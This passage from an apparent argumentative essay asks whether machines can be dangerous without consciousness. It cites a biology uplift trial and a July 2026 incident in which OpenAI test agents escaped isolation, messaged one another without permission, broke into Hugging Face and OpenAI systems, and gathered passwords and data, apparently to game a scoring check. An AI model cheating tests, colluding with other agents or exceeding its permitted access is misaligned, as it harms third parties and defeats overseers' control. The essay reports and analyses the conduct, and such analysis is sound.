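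AISI's result for written plans was more worrying. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely as those with only the internet to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus. The two findings are compatible, because a person can write a good plan and still ruin the cells when carrying it out.

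The trial gives good reason not to assume that a model with high marks in biology makes every user dangerous. But it offers little support for a human spark, because all 153 participants were conscious people with living bodies, and about 94 percent of them still failed. They lacked laboratory skill, and the models often gave them wrong information about materials. Better models might correct that, but nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with models from 2026.

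### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In the tests of network attack and persuasion, people told the AI what to do, so a defender of premise 3b who sets misuse aside could accept those results and still say that no machine will cause trouble nobody asked for. An incident in July 2026 is harder to reconcile with that position.

To test how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of *agents*, copies of a model that can take actions on a computer. It meant to keep them isolated from one another and from the internet. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them contacted one another and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Most were copies of a research model that OpenAI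 had not intended to release, and a small share were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

The agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems and obtained passwords and a limited amount of private data. They later gained control of some of OpenAI's own research computers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the events did not affect the company's products or customer data. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents also got into systems belonging to another company's customer and a user's account on another service.

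The agents were apparently trying to pass the test. Many had tasks that could not be solved in the permitted way, so they looked for a way to cheat. They had already found a way to produce the right answers, but wrote that the scoring program would reject answers obtained by cheating. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI had not included such a check, so the agents could have submitted their answers days earlier and passed.

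OpenAI names four patterns that contributed: cheating for a higher score, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without permission, and adopting goals from other agents. It does not list hostility to people. When the agents were blocked, they tried to find a way around, whether or not they wanted anything in Searle's sense.

Some of this behaviour fits the argument about instrumental goals. OpenAI reports that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting information, passwords and access that might be useful to the group. But some also risked failing their own tasks by running experiments whose results could help the others. An agent pursuing only its own score would not do that. One researcher suggested to METR that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain the experiments.

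A minority of the agents wrote that the attack was unethical and refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the others from moving private data. Of 533 agents that had been in contact with the group for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90 percent soon joined in, although some may have done so only briefly.

The reasons for the attack are less well established than its scale. The investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and could not run the main model themselves. The records were so long that they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them, although it was one of the two models involved. They warn that Sol made mistakes and may have described the agents too charitably. An agent's written reasoning may also leave out some of what caused its actions.

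### How much people contributed

People created many of the conditions for the attack. OpenAI had asked the agents to break into software, though not Hugging Face's, and had run them without safeguards it uses in its public products. Before the incident, its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test. According to OpenAI, earlier training had also rewarded some elaborate cheating, which may have made the agents more likely to cheat here.

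People also missed warnings. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed agents communicating and reaching the internet without permission. A security alert on 27 June led staff to more suspicious activity, but Axios reports that they decided not to stop the test. OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

Better safeguards might therefore have prevented the attack. In a later experiment, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT could make a model more than 100 times less likely to break into the surrounding computer systems during the same kind of test. So the incident is a poor guide to how often an ordinary chatbot would do this.

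A machine can be dangerous even when people are to blame for the harm it does. There was plenty of human carelessness at Chernobyl, and the reactor was still dangerous. So a defender of premise 3b, the claim that a machine without the spark cannot be dangerous, can't rescue it by arguing that human carelessness was the real cause. OpenAI itself says the agents took "dangerous actions that no human directed".

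### What this means for premise 3b

If premises 2 and 3b were both true, no machine could break into a company's computers without being asked to. OpenAI's agents did this, so at least one premise is false. Premise 3b is false for this kind of harm if the agents lack X, and premise 2 is false if they have it. The argument fails whether or not the agents are conscious.

The same reasoning applies to persuading people in typed conversations and to taking over an undefended network, but only under the conditions tested. It does not apply to making a virus, because the trial did not show that AI helped novices complete the work.

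A defender can still say that premise 3b is only about much greater harm. The Hugging Face intrusion was serious but not a catastrophe, and people regained control. Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July, and OpenAI began stopping the remaining tests on 19 July after another security alert. Many of the agents had already stopped early on 12 July, and METR could not find out why, so we don't know how much further they would have gone.

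Nobody has yet observed a lasting loss of human control over AI systems. Agents could cause one by outwitting people only if they kept going while people actively tried to stop them. The agents in July got in one another's way and spent days trying to get around a check that did not exist. We can't tell from the results so far whether more capable versions of the same systems would do better or whether lasting success requires some property that they lack.
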